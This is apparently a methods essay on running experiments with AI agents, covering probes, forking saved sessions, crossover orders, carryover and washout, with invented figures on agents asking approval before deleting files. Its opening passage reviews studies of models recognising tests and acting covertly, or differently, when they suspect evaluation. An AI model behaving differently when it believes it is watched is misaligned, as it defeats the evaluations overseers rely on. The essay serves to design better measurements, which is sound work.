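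Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews a 2025 study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also reviews a 2026 study of open models in which similar edits had at most small effects on their answers. An experimenter should therefore record signs of suspicion at each probe and check whether they become more common during the run. Discarding the suspicious answers would leave a non-random set of situations and miss cases where the agent recognised the test but did not say so.

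### Three kinds of probe

The amount of disturbance depends on what the agent receives. The ranking below is a judgement based on how each method works.

| Method | What the agent receives | Effect on the answer | Effect on later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the rule | A message that names the rule | Likely, because the question is a reminder | Likely while the exchange stays in the context |
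| Task that looks like ordinary work | A request to tidy a folder | Smaller, unless the agent recognises a test | Possible, through practice and changed files |
| Passive reading of logs | Nothing new | None from the reading itself | None from the reading itself |

Direct questions are easy to ask, but the answers often predict behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of what they would do had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, and the descriptions understated harmful behaviour. Asking a model to choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22. Direct questions can still show what an agent can recall about a rule. The experimenter can save them for the end of a run, when they can't affect later measurements.

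Work-like tasks measure what the agent does, and can create situations that would otherwise be rare. They take more effort to build, and an odd request can reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

Logs record what the agent did in its normal work, and reading them adds nothing to its context. Neither does taking an activation reading during that work. But neither method helps much if the relevant situation never arises. An agent that deletes nothing all week gives no evidence about whether it would have asked before deleting something. Logs are the best main measure when the rule applies often, and tasks that resemble the agent's normal work can cover the rare cases.

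### Randomising the number of probes

The most direct way to measure the effect of probing is to randomly assign whole runs to no probes, a few or many, and compare an outcome that can be measured without probing. In the seven-day example, this could be the share of file deletions in the last two nightly clean-ups for which the agent first asked for approval.

Every run should include the same files to clean up. Otherwise, probes might make an agent so cautious that it stops trying to delete files, which would change both the agent's behaviour and the occasions being counted. Whoever scores the logs should not know how many probes each run received.

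This comparison measures the effect of probing that lasts into ordinary work. To check whether a probe distorts the answer it gets, the experimenter can give every run one final staged request after the last clean-up. If runs with no earlier probes behave differently in that request than in the clean-up, earlier probes cannot be the cause. The difference could still come from the tasks themselves, so the two should be as similar as possible.

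Probes also interrupt the agent and add text, which can make the next compaction happen sooner. Another group could receive unrelated messages of the same length at the same times. If those messages changed obedience as much as the probes did, the interruption or the extra text would be a more likely cause than the probes' content.

Suppose the experimenter has 30 runs and assigns ten to each number of probes. In each group of ten, five runs use instruction A all week and five use instruction B, which also gives the reason for the rule. The invented results below show the percentage of occasions in the final clean-ups when the agents asked for approval.

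| Probes during the week | Instruction A | Instruction B | Average | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| 7 (one a day) | 66 | 82 | 74 | 16 |
| 28 (four a day) | 82 | 90 | 86 | 8 |

On average, 28 probes raise obedience by 16 points. If runs with the same instruction and number of probes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten runs is 10 × √(2/10), or about 4.5 points. The 95 percent interval extends about 9 points either side of the estimate, from about 7 to 25 points. For seven probes, the estimate is 4 points and the interval runs from about −5 to 13, so the result does not show that one probe a day is harmless.

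The last column matters more for choosing an instruction. The 28 probes raise obedience by 22 points under A but only 10 under B, perhaps because they act as reminders that agents under B need less. A study that probed every run four times a day would show B ahead by 8 points, although B leads by 20 in unprobed work. If the probes had raised obedience equally under both instructions, the study would still show the 20-point lead.

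That change in B's advantage, from 20 points to 8, is harder to measure than the average effect. It compares four groups of five runs, so its standard error is 2 × 10/√5, or about 9 points, and the interval around the 12-point change is about −6 to 30. Even with 32 runs, eight for each combination of instruction and probe count (0 or 28), the margin would still be about ±14 points. With so few runs, the experimenter could not rule out that probing favours one instruction, and would do better to keep probes rare and compare A with B mainly through the logs.

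## Can the probe be put to a copy of the agent?

An experimenter who worries that probes will disturb a run can copy the agent partway through, probe the copy and leave the original alone. Human trials have no equivalent, because researchers can't copy a patient.

To send a side-branch probe, the experimenter pauses the run and saves the agent's context and environment together. A copy started from this saved point receives the probe, and the original then resumes. In the seven-day example, the experimenter could ask a new copy about the approval rule every hour without ever asking the original.

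Nothing the copy writes should reach the original agent, because even a few lines can change what an agent does. In *Second Thought*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of an agent's conversation while the agent waited for a tool to finish. The copies checked its assumptions, recalled earlier constraints, planned next steps and suggested alternatives. The researchers then added the copies' short notes to the agent's context. With these notes, agents needed fewer steps on average in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the success rate rose by more than 10 points in two of them.

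### What a saved point must include

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Context | The copy has the files but not the instructions and history behind them |
| Files | The copy remembers edits that are missing from its disk |
| Running processes | Half-finished programs and open databases vanish |
| Memory store | The copy reads the wrong version of its notes, or writes notes that the original later reads |
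| Clock | Time appears to jump, and scheduled jobs start early or late |
| Random state | Chance events, such as a tool failing, come in a different order |

An agent's memory store is often outside the machine where the agent works, so copying the machine can leave the original agent and the copy using the same store. The experimenter has to copy the store as well and connect the copied agent to the new store.

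Random state is easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used a test environment whose tools failed at random either 5 or 20 percent of the time. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so the model could not cause variation. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times, but the saved data omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed.

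When all five copies started from the same random seed, they matched one another but differed from the original's continuation in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. Saving the position in the random number sequence removed every mismatch. An experimenter should therefore compare the copies with the original, since copies can match one another and still share a fault. The comparison should cover more than the final score, which never changed in this test because the script retried each failed call until it worked.

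To estimate how the agent tends to respond to a probe, the experimenter needs copies that behave like the original on average, but they don't have to repeat exactly what the original would have done. Exact repetition may be impossible when another company hosts the model. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

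Restarting can itself affect an agent, so some copies should be restarted and continue without a probe. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores proposed diagnoses of an agent's failure, includes a placebo of this kind. It replaces one of the agent's actions, as the diagnosis suggests, and runs five continuations from that point. It also runs five that restart in the same way but keep the agent's original action. Because both sets include the restart, the difference between them excludes its effect.

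### Saving the disk or copying a live session

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that saves a checkpoint after every turn. A turn is one message from the model, with its tool calls and their results. Each checkpoint contains the agent's context and the full disk of its virtual machine. The system bans background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when a turn ends. The checkpoints can therefore leave out the machine's working memory, which would take far more storage to save.

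Each checkpoint stores only the parts of the disk that changed during the turn, so its size depends on how much the agent wrote. Despite saving after every turn, SPROUT cut the time per training step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours, because new attempts could start from work that earlier ones had finished. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) reports about 4.4 seconds per checkpoint for a simpler system that also saves files and the agent's state but no running processes. At that speed, hourly checkpoints for a week would take about 12 minutes in total.

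SPROUT bans background processes, so it would not suit an agent that leaves a program running overnight. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA that copies a live session, including its processes, memory, files and internal network. The original and the copy share memory until one of them changes it, and only the changed parts take up extra space. The system can also stop the original's processes while keeping their memory in place, which suits a run that has to wait while its copy answers a probe.

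Guo and colleagues tested it on a chip-design program. Copying a session took 1.03 seconds for one design, compared with 86.5 seconds to save the session to disk and load it into a new process. For a larger design, the times were 3.0 and 185.7 seconds. Six copies of the smaller session used 7.5 gigabytes of memory at first and 12.2 after each had done some work, compared with 25.1 and 27.9 for six separate sessions. These timings exclude the language model, whose work in each copy may well take longer than the copying. Copying the context adds little computation, because a server can reuse its work on the text that the original and the copies share, as it does in *Second Thought*.

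### Why to copy between turns

SPROUT saves state only between turns because a copy made mid-turn would have no suitable point in the conversation to continue from. For example, if the model writes a message with three tool calls, it has already committed to all three. After the second call, the files have changed, but the model has not yet seen any results.

Restarting a model partway through a message may also make its answers worse. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a multiple-choice exam, then kept the opening of each answer and had the model write the rest again. Accuracy dropped substantially whether they cut the answer at the 25th token or the 200th. Their explanation is that the model commits to a line of reasoning early, so a late restart disrupts it.

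That explanation seems incomplete. A model generates each token from the text so far, so regenerating the rest of an answer from the same text with the same settings should on average do no harm. The drop suggests that something else differed, such as the sampling settings or the selection of answers. In a related test, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) scored sets of answers by majority vote and found that branching early worked better than branching late. But answers with a long shared opening tend to share its mistakes, which makes a vote less useful. The mismatch between files and context is the stronger reason to copy between turns.

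### Starting two conditions from the same point

An experimenter can also use copies to compare conditions, by starting several from one saved point, giving instruction A to half of them and instruction B to the rest, and letting them all work for the same length of time. Both groups inherit the same history, so the run's own peculiarity *r* cancels, as it roughly does when one run works under A and then B. With copies, neither condition comes first, so the period effect *p*₁ − *p*₂ also cancels and A leaves no carryover *c* in B's results.

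The history before the saved point can still favour one condition. If the original agent was working under instruction A, the A copies continue as before, while the B copies have to switch instructions with a context full of work done under A. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested failed to make such a switch. The experimenter can take half of the saved points from runs under A and half from runs under B, then check whether the difference in results between A and B copies depends on which instruction the original run was under.

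In a physics simulation, one pair of copies may be enough. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses such pairs, whose branches differ only in the change the experimenter makes. Two copies of a language-model agent can diverge even under the same condition, so each condition needs several copies. Akewar and Ranjan, who could not set a seed for their agent, repeated each comparison and randomised which branch ran first. Randomising the order protects against changes in a hosted model during the day.

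Suppose there are *n* saved points, each from a different run, and *m* copies per condition at each point. Let *d*ᵢ be the average score of the B copies at point *i* minus the average score of the A copies. The estimate is

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*,

and its variance is

(*τ*² + 2*σ*²/*m*) / *n*.

Here *τ*² is the variance in B's true advantage between saved points. For example, B may help more on a day when the rule has nearly vanished from the agent's summary. *σ*² is the variance between copies that start from the same point under the same condition. The formula assumes *σ*² is the same for A and B and that copies vary independently. Adding saved points shrinks both terms, but adding copies per point shrinks only the *σ*² term.

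### An example with six saved points

Suppose the experimenter takes one saved point from each of six runs and starts four copies per instruction. Each copy works for 12 hours, including a nightly clean-up. The scores, which are invented, are the percentage of file deletions for which the copies first asked for approval.

| Run | Instruction before the saved point | A copies | B copies | B minus A |
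|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 70 | 84 | 14 |
| 2 | A | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| 3 | A | 62 | 74 | 12 |
| 4 | B | 48 | 73 | 25 |
| 5 | B | 75 | 85 | 10 |
| 6 | B | 58 | 80 | 22 |

B leads by 18 points on average. The six differences have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the standard error is 6.8/√6, or about 2.8. With only six differences, the 95 percent interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 11 to 25 points. If the same 12 averages had come from 12 unrelated runs, the standard error would have been about 4.5.

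The variance of the six differences is 46. If copies under the same instruction at the same point have a standard deviation of 8 points, they contribute 2 × 64/4 = 32 of this. The remaining 14 is a rough estimate of *τ*², the variance of B's true advantage between saved points, which gives a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. Doubling the number of copies at each point would reduce the standard error to about 2.2, and doubling the number of saved points would reduce it to about 2.0. Both options need 96 copies, but the second also needs six more runs.

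B's lead is 17 points in the runs that began under A and 19 in those that began under B. The earlier instruction seems to make little difference, though three runs of each are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 48 copies use 24 days of agent time in total, but they can work in parallel. They show the effect of each instruction over 12 hours, not over a week.

A pass/fail score gives less information per copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned a study with 288 saved states and three continuations per version. They expected a standard error of 3 to 3.5 percentage points, small enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 to 10 points.

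### Two comparisons from real agents

Min and colleagues used this design at 590 points in their compaction study, comparing copies given the recent history with copies given the new summary. They ran five copies per condition at an agent's first compaction and three at later ones, and each copy took up to five actions. The summary led to 0.13 more blocked or repeated actions per copy after one action and 0.51 more after five, so the effect depended on how long the copies ran.

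The 590 points came from only 140 tasks, and points from the same task are not independent. The error bars treat them as independent, so the bars may be too narrow. Min and colleagues rebuilt each state by repeating the agent's recorded actions, but did not check that the result was identical each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches when they tested resets and restored copies in the same environment, but they tried only 15 tasks.

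*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) compared two instructions inside much longer runs, some lasting 107 hours. The agents worked on open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. At set points in a run, the system made four copies of the agent's files and started each copy with an empty conversation. After a fixed amount of work, it kept only the copy with the highest score.

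Two of the four copies were also told to choose a different approach from the current one. If this instruction had no effect, one of those two should win half the time. They won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 38 to 53 percent. The instruction is therefore unlikely to have helped much, but it may have helped slightly or done moderate harm.

Counting wins also leaves out how far apart the scores were, so comparing average scores could have revealed more. The instruction included a warning that results might get worse before they got better, yet each copy had only about 6 percent of the run's budget. A new approach may have needed longer to improve the results.

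Because the copies started with empty conversations, the result applies only to agents that inherit files without the history behind them. That history seems to matter, since on 11 of the tasks the system averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 when its copies kept their conversation and 0.71 when they started with an empty one. A copy made from files alone is therefore a poor way to learn how the original would behave.

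### What a copy leaves out

The experimenter can copy only what they control, which excludes live websites, customers and other people's agents. A copy that uses the same online account as the original can change what the original finds there, and any email it sends to a customer is a real one. The experimenter can block outgoing messages or replace outside services with simulated ones, but the copy then works in a different environment and may notice the difference. For studies in physical settings, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes copying a digital representation of the situation, so the comparison can be only as realistic as that representation.

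When the other agents are part of the experiment, the experimenter can copy the whole group. *SocioVerse2* (2026) does this with a simulated society. In one study of how opinions spread, it split a run at step four of eight and added a media campaign to one branch at step five. The paper attributes every later difference between the branches to what the researchers scheduled after the split. But with language-model agents, some of the difference could be chance, so each condition needs several copies of the group, just as it would with a single agent.

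Probing a copy shows how the agent would respond at that moment, but not what the response would have led to in the real run. The experimenter can learn part of this by letting a probed copy and an unprobed copy both work for another day. The average difference over many such pairs estimates the probe's carryover, meaning its effect on the agent's later work. This estimate leaves out effects that depend on other people, such as a colleague who stops sending requests after the agent refuses one.

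The probe can also shift the copy's state before the copy answers, as Martorell and Bianchi's questions did. Using a new copy for every question stops one question from influencing the next, but a leading question can still bias its own answer.

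## In what order should the conditions come?

Copies are less useful when the agent works on live systems, or when the experimenter wants to observe each condition for days within one run. One condition then has to come first, and the second starts with whatever the first left behind.

### Half the runs in each order

In a two-period crossover, or AB/BA design, the experimenter randomly assigns half the runs to condition A followed by B and the other half to B followed by A. In the seven-day example, every run would switch instructions once, in the middle of the week.

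As before, *a* and *b* are the average scores under the two conditions, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the effects of measuring early and late. Each condition now has its own carryover term, where *c*(A) is the average carryover from A into the second half and *c*(B) is the average carryover from B.

| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | *a* + *p*₁ | *b* + *p*₂ + *c*(A) |
| B then A | *b* + *p*₁ | *a* + *p*₂ + *c*(B) |

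Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show what an experimenter can learn from each half. In the first half, B's score minus A's is

(*b* + *p*₁) − (*a* + *p*₁) = *b* − *a*,

which is the effect the experimenter wants. In the second half, the same subtraction gives

(*b* + *p*₂ + *c*(A)) − (*a* + *p*₂ + *c*(B)) = (*b* − *a*) + *δ*,

where *δ* = *c*(A) − *c*(B) is the carryover gap. Pooling means averaging the two results, which gives

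(*b* − *a*) + *δ*/2.

The period effects cancel in each half because both groups reach that half at the same point in their runs. Carryover cancels only if the two conditions leave the same amount of it on average. It doesn't have to be zero, and it can differ from run to run.

In *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023) simulated 4,000 trials in which the treatment had a true effect of 2 points and left 1 point of carryover, while the control left none. The standard analysis estimated the effect at 1.5 points on average, which is too low by half the difference in carryover, as the algebra predicts.

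### Equal and unequal carryover

Suppose that in the first half of the week, agents obey the approval rule 60 percent of the time under instruction A and 80 percent under B. Without carryover, both rates would be 10 points lower in the second half, because repeated compaction has weakened the rule. The table adds two hypothetical patterns of carryover to these rates. In the first pattern, whichever instruction came first raises the second-half rate by 6 points. In the second, A raises it by 2 points and B by 14, because agents under B copy the reason for the rule into their memory files.

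| Carryover from A and B | Order | First half | Second half | B minus A within the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | A then B | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| 6 and 6 | B then A | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| 2 and 14 | A then B | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| 2 and 14 | B then A | 80 | 64 | 16 |

With equal carryover, B leads by 20 points in both halves (80 − 60 and 76 − 56), so the pooled estimate is correct. With unequal carryover, B's lead falls to 8 points in the second half (72 − 64), and the pooled estimate is 14, 6 points too low. The gap is 2 − 14 = −12.

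Similar results in the two orders don't guarantee that carryover is equal. Here the results differ by 8 points when the pooled estimate is right and by only 4 when it is wrong, because the period effect also makes them differ.

The gap can also include something other than carryover. If giving a reason helps more once the rule has faded from the agent's summary, B's lead will grow in the second half even without carryover. Liu and Zhang formally define the gap as the difference between the effects in the two periods, so it includes both carryover and this kind of change, and the AB/BA data cannot separate them.

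The experimenter should average the differences within each order, then average those two results. If 20 runs went A then B and 10 went B then A, a plain average of all 30 differences in the equal-carryover example would be 18.7 instead of 20, because the period effect would no longer cancel.

The first-half result is worth reporting separately, since carryover cannot affect it. Medical researchers often leave it out. In *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure and found that only 16 gave first-period results separately.

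### What the second half adds

Using the second half as well makes the estimate more precise. Liu and Zhang reanalysed a survey experiment that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston published in 2021. In it, 453 people said how much they supported government spending on "welfare" and, separately, on "assistance to the poor", in random order. In the first answers alone, support for "welfare" was 0.289 points lower than for "assistance to the poor" on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. Pooling both answers gave a difference of 0.278, with a standard error of 0.033. Reaching that precision with first answers alone would have taken about 4.5 times as many people.

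Pooling does not always improve precision. Suppose there are *n* runs, half in each order. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the variances between runs in the first and second halves, and let *k* be the covariance, which is positive when runs that score high in the first half also tend to score high in the second. If these are the same for both orders, the variance of the first-half estimate is 4*v*₁/*n* and the variance of the pooled estimate is (*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*k*)/*n*. Pooling is therefore more precise when

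*k* > (*v*₂ − 3*v*₁)/2.

If a run's two halves are unrelated, *k* is zero, and pooling helps as long as the second half is less than three times as variable as the first. Agent runs could exceed that limit, because small early differences between them can grow into different approaches to the work. A few pilot runs would show whether they exceed it.

The gain also looks smaller when designs are compared by agent time instead of by number of runs. Patients are hard to recruit, but an experimenter can start as many agents as the budget allows. Twenty crossover runs of seven days use the same agent time as 40 runs of three and a half days under one instruction each. If both halves are equally variable, the crossover's variance is 1 − *ρ* times that of the short runs, where *ρ* is the correlation between a run's two halves. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of zero gives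 no gain. In the survey experiment, the correlation was about 0.54. The short runs would also provide no data on the second half of the week.

Extra precision can make a biased estimate more misleading. With 20 runs, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 4.5 points for the first half alone and 2.2 for the pooled estimate. Pooling gives a smaller typical error, with bias and random error combined, only if the gap is below about 8 points. With 80 runs the limit falls to about 4, because more runs reduce random error but not bias.

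### Returning to the first condition

An experimenter with only a few runs might use the order ABBA within each run, giving each instruction two 42-hour stretches. This order cancels a straight-line trend because A's positions (first and fourth) have the same average as B's (second and third). It does not cancel a curved trend, as the invented examples below show. The figures are the changes in obedience since the first stretch that would occur whichever instruction was in use.

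| Trend | Stretch 1 (A) | Stretch 2 (B) | Stretch 3 (B) | Stretch 4 (A) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | −6 | −12 | −18 | −9 | −9 |
| Fast, then slow | 0 | −12 | −16 | −18 | −9 | −14 |
| Slow, then fast | 0 | −2 | −6 | −18 | −9 | −4 |

In the second row, B looks 5 points worse than it is, and in the third it looks 5 points better. Compaction could plausibly produce either curve, because the rule might lose most of its detail in the first few summaries or survive intact until one summary drops it.

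If half the runs use the order BAAB, each condition appears equally often in each stretch, so a trend of any shape cancels on average. Unequal carryover still biases the pooled result. If carryover lasts for one stretch and adds the same amount to whichever condition follows, the bias is a quarter of the difference between the two conditions' carryover, instead of half.

Under the same assumptions, the orders ABB and BAA remove the bias completely. With carryover of 2 points from A and 14 from B, B leads by 20 points in the first stretch and 8 in the second. In the third, B follows B and gains 14, while A follows A and gains 2, so B leads by 32. The average of 20, 8 and 32 is 20, the correct answer. More generally, *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) recommends designs with more than two periods or orders when carryover is substantial.

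Agents can easily break those assumptions. Suppose B leads the agent to write a note that adds 12 points under A for the rest of the run, but nothing under B, which already gives the reason. B's lead across the three stretches would be 20, 8 and 8 points, averaging 12. The plain AB/BA design would have given 14, so the third stretch makes the estimate worse.

*Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) allows for such cases by defining a separate carryover effect for a condition one, two or more periods back, which can also depend on the other conditions in the sequence. With two conditions, each of these effects has eight versions by the fourth period. An experiment with a few dozen runs can't estimate them all, so the experimenter has to either assume that most are negligible or prevent carryover.

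### Four conditions

Four conditions can come in 24 different orders. A Latin square needs only four of them and places each condition once in every position. The simplest version shifts the letters by one each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Its weakness, as MacKenzie (2013) points out in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, is that B comes straight after A in three of the four orders. Any help or harm from A therefore mostly affects B.

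*Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) describes squares that avoid this. Here is one for four conditions.

| Order | Which condition follows which |
|---|---|
| ABDC | B follows A, D follows B, C follows D |
| BCAD | C follows B, A follows C, D follows A |
| CDBA | D follows C, B follows D, A follows B |
| DACB | A follows D, C follows A, B follows C |

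There are 12 ways for one condition to follow a different one, and each appears once. Each condition also appears once in every position, so period effects cancel if each order has the same number of runs.

In a square for any even number of conditions, the first order runs through the first condition, the second, the last, the third, the second-to-last and so on until none remain. Each further order replaces every condition in the previous order with the next one, and the last condition with the first. An odd number of conditions needs twice as many orders as conditions. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* (Jiang and Chinchilli, 2026) analyses an asthma trial that compared three treatments in this way, with 210 patients spread over all six possible orders.

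A Williams square can leave much less carryover bias than a plain Latin square. Suppose carryover from condition D adds 14 points to the next condition's score, and carryover from each of the others adds 2. In the plain square, A follows D three times and gains an average of 10.5 points, while B follows A three times and gains only 1.5. A therefore looks 9 points better against B than it should. In the Williams square, A, B and C each gain 4.5 points, so comparisons among them are fair. D gains only 1.5 because it never follows itself, so it looks 3 points worse against the others than it should.

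Jiang and Chinchilli describe fixing this by repeating the last condition in every order, which gives ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB. Each condition then follows every condition once, including itself, and all four gain 4 points. This again works only if carryover lasts for one stretch and affects every condition equally. Williams also gave designs that balance conditions more than one stretch back, but with four conditions they need 12 orders.

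### The order of probes

A Williams square can also set the order of probes, or the order of options within one prompt. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a ten-by-ten square to vary the order of ten approaches to therapy in a list shown to 16 language models. A model receives all the options in such a list at once, but an agent may act on one probe before it receives the next.

Task order can affect how an agent with memory performs later. *LifeMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, reports a score of 44.13 with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.63 when the order was random. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.02 and 44.34. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the tasks that two existing systems used to build their memories, then froze the memories and gave the same programming test each time. Scores varied noticeably with the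 order.

The effect does not always show in the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), memories from earlier research tasks made almost no difference to the final scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. In another comparison, Opus 5 received either the notes matched to its task or shuffled ones. With the matched notes, it scored 51.8 points lower after a quarter of its budget but 1.6 points higher at the end. The comparison covered only four tasks, so chance may explain much of that swing, but measuring only at the end would have missed it.

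Suppose the seven-day study uses four probes: a staged request to tidy a folder (T), a request to free up disk space (F), an email asking the agent to delete a colleague's old drafts (E), and a direct question about the approval rule (Q). Asking Q reminds the agent of the rule, so Q comes last in every run, and the experimenter balances the order of only the other three. This takes six orders: TFE, TEF, FTE, FET, ETF and EFT.

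Each order should appear equally often under instructions A and B. If every run used TFE, the comparison of A and B would still be fair, but the result for E would apply only to agents that had already received T and F. Those earlier requests might act as reminders and shrink B's lead. With six orders, E comes first in a third of the runs, and the experimenter can check whether B's lead is larger in those runs.

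### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists call it asymmetric transfer when doing condition A first affects performance under B differently from how doing B first affects performance under A. MacKenzie traces the idea to Poulton and Freeman's 1966 paper, *Unwanted asymmetrical transfer effects with balanced experimental designs*.

A statistics tutorial, *Carryover Effects (3 of 4)*, gives an example in which unequal carryover reverses the result. Condition A scores 8 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, while condition B scores 5 and 15. A is ahead by 3 points among people with no earlier experience, but averaging both positions puts B ahead by 1, at 10 against 9.

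Counterbalancing, which means using each order equally often, cannot fix this, because one condition can still affect what follows more than another does. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, calls it only a partial solution for this reason. MacKenzie recommends checking afterwards for a difference between the groups given different orders, but such a test often misses a difference large enough to matter.

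Millar (1983) argued in *Asymmetrical Transfer* that the problem was much more common in drug experiments than researchers realised. The causes he listed included practice, strategies that people adopt under one treatment and keep under the next, and learning that depends on being in the same drugged state. In *Clinical trial design*, also published that year, he recommended separate groups.

The effect appears in memory training too. *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training* found that practice at recalling circles in reverse order harmed later training with letters, while practice with letters did not harm later training with circles. This is a single experiment, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, caution that isolated reports of asymmetric transfer often come from studies too small to detect effects reliably.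 They suggest the asymmetry may arise because training transfers more readily when it strengthens an ability that many tasks use, or when the practised task is more demanding than the other.

Switching between conditions more often may not prevent carryover. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* used separate groups because people can carry a strategy into a condition where it does not fit, and it describes this as most likely when the conditions are randomly interleaved. An agent that builds a checklist under B could keep using it through every later stretch of A, however often the experimenter switches.

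Greenwald also notes that people who experience several conditions may notice the contrast between them, guess the experiment's purpose and respond to that guess. He suggests disguising the change by varying several irrelevant things at the same time. An experimenter could reword a few unrelated lines of the system prompt at each switch, so that the approval rule is not the only part to change. The same lines must change in both orders.

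Whether to use separate runs depends on where the results will apply. In Greenwald's view, separate runs are not automatically better, because an agent given only one condition is also working in a particular context. A company that plans to move agents from instruction A to instruction B while they work needs to know how B performs after A. If it will start new agents under B instead, it needs the result for B from the first half of the run.

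### Conditions that should not share a run

Crossover trials suit treatments that temporarily relieve a stable illness, such as asthma or migraine. Li and colleagues note that they do not suit a vaccine, because the patient enters the second period permanently changed. Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives the example of people who have learned deep breathing. They may keep doing it when told not to, so they cannot return to the untaught condition.

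Sparrow and colleagues, for example, gave sixteen people with Parkinson's disease three months of balance training and three months of usual care. Seven of the participants had the training first.

| Order | Balance score after first period | Balance score after second period |
|---|---|---|
| Training, then usual care | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Usual care, then training | 20.2 | 22.3 |

In the first period, people receiving training were 4.8 points ahead of those receiving usual care. In the second, they were 1.8 points behind, because the people receiving usual care had already trained and kept most of the benefit. Pooling the periods gives training an advantage of only 1.5 points. This is a poor estimate of the true benefit, which is uncertain because the trial was small and the group that trained first started 0.8 points ahead.

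Two conditions can share an agent's run if the second would give the same results without the first. They should not share a run if either leaves lasting skills, files or damage that the experimenter cannot undo. The table applies this rule to some common conditions, judging by how each one works.

| Condition | What it can leave behind | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of an instruction | Text, summaries and notes | Both orders, if the experimenter can remove the traces or defend the assumption that they are equal |
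| Access to web search | Facts the agent has already found | Both orders, with unrelated tasks in each half |
| Permission to write and keep scripts | Scripts that go on working | Separate runs |
| Permission to delete without approval | Missing files | Separate runs |
| An instruction to bargain harshly with other agents | The other agents' records of it | Separate groups of agents |

A lasting condition can still come last in a run if some runs never receive it. All the runs start under A, and halfway through the experimenter randomly switches half of them to B and leaves the rest under A. Both groups then carry the same history, so the difference in the second half is

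(*b* + *p*₂ + *c*(A)) − (*a* + *p*₂ + *c*(A)) = *b* − *a*,

provided that A's carryover affects both groups equally. Of the 33 papers that Liu and Zhang reviewed, 14 gave everyone the same first period in this way. The result shows what happens when an agent moves to B after half a week under A, and the damage that B does cannot affect any measurement of A.

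## How long must the gap between conditions be, and can a test show it was long enough?

When two conditions share a run, the experimenter can try to remove the effects of the first before measuring the second. Medical researchers call this a washout. In a physical washout, the patient takes neither treatment for a while. In an analytic washout, the patient starts the second treatment immediately, and the researchers ignore the first measurements after the switch or give them less weight.

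### How medical trials choose the length

In drug trials, the gap needed depends on how fast the body removes the drug. *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), a drug-regulation guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), recommends at least five half-lives. When patients take repeated doses, the second treatment may start immediately after the first, provided it lasts long enough for the old drug to leave the body and the new one to reach a steady level. If a drug leaves too slowly for a practical gap, the guideline allows each treatment to be given to a separate group of patients.

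The same choice arises in trials where a single patient switches back and forth between treatments several times. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid, 2026) discusses a hypothetical trial comparing how two exercise routines affect blood sugar. For 24 to 48 hours after a bout of exercise, muscles respond differently to insulin, so a test the day after a switch may still reflect the old routine. The patient could exercise once a week and take the test the next day, but collecting the same number of tests would then take seven times as long. Dropping the data from the first day of each week adds less time. It also avoids leaving the patient untreated, and the old treatment fades while the new one takes effect.

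An analytic washout works only if researchers assume the right carryover length. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, call this assumption untestable. Carryover can be observed only after a switch, so a patient who switches treatments only a few times provides little information about how long it lasts. Researchers running these trials also assume that the illness is stable and that the patient returns to the same baseline after each treatment.

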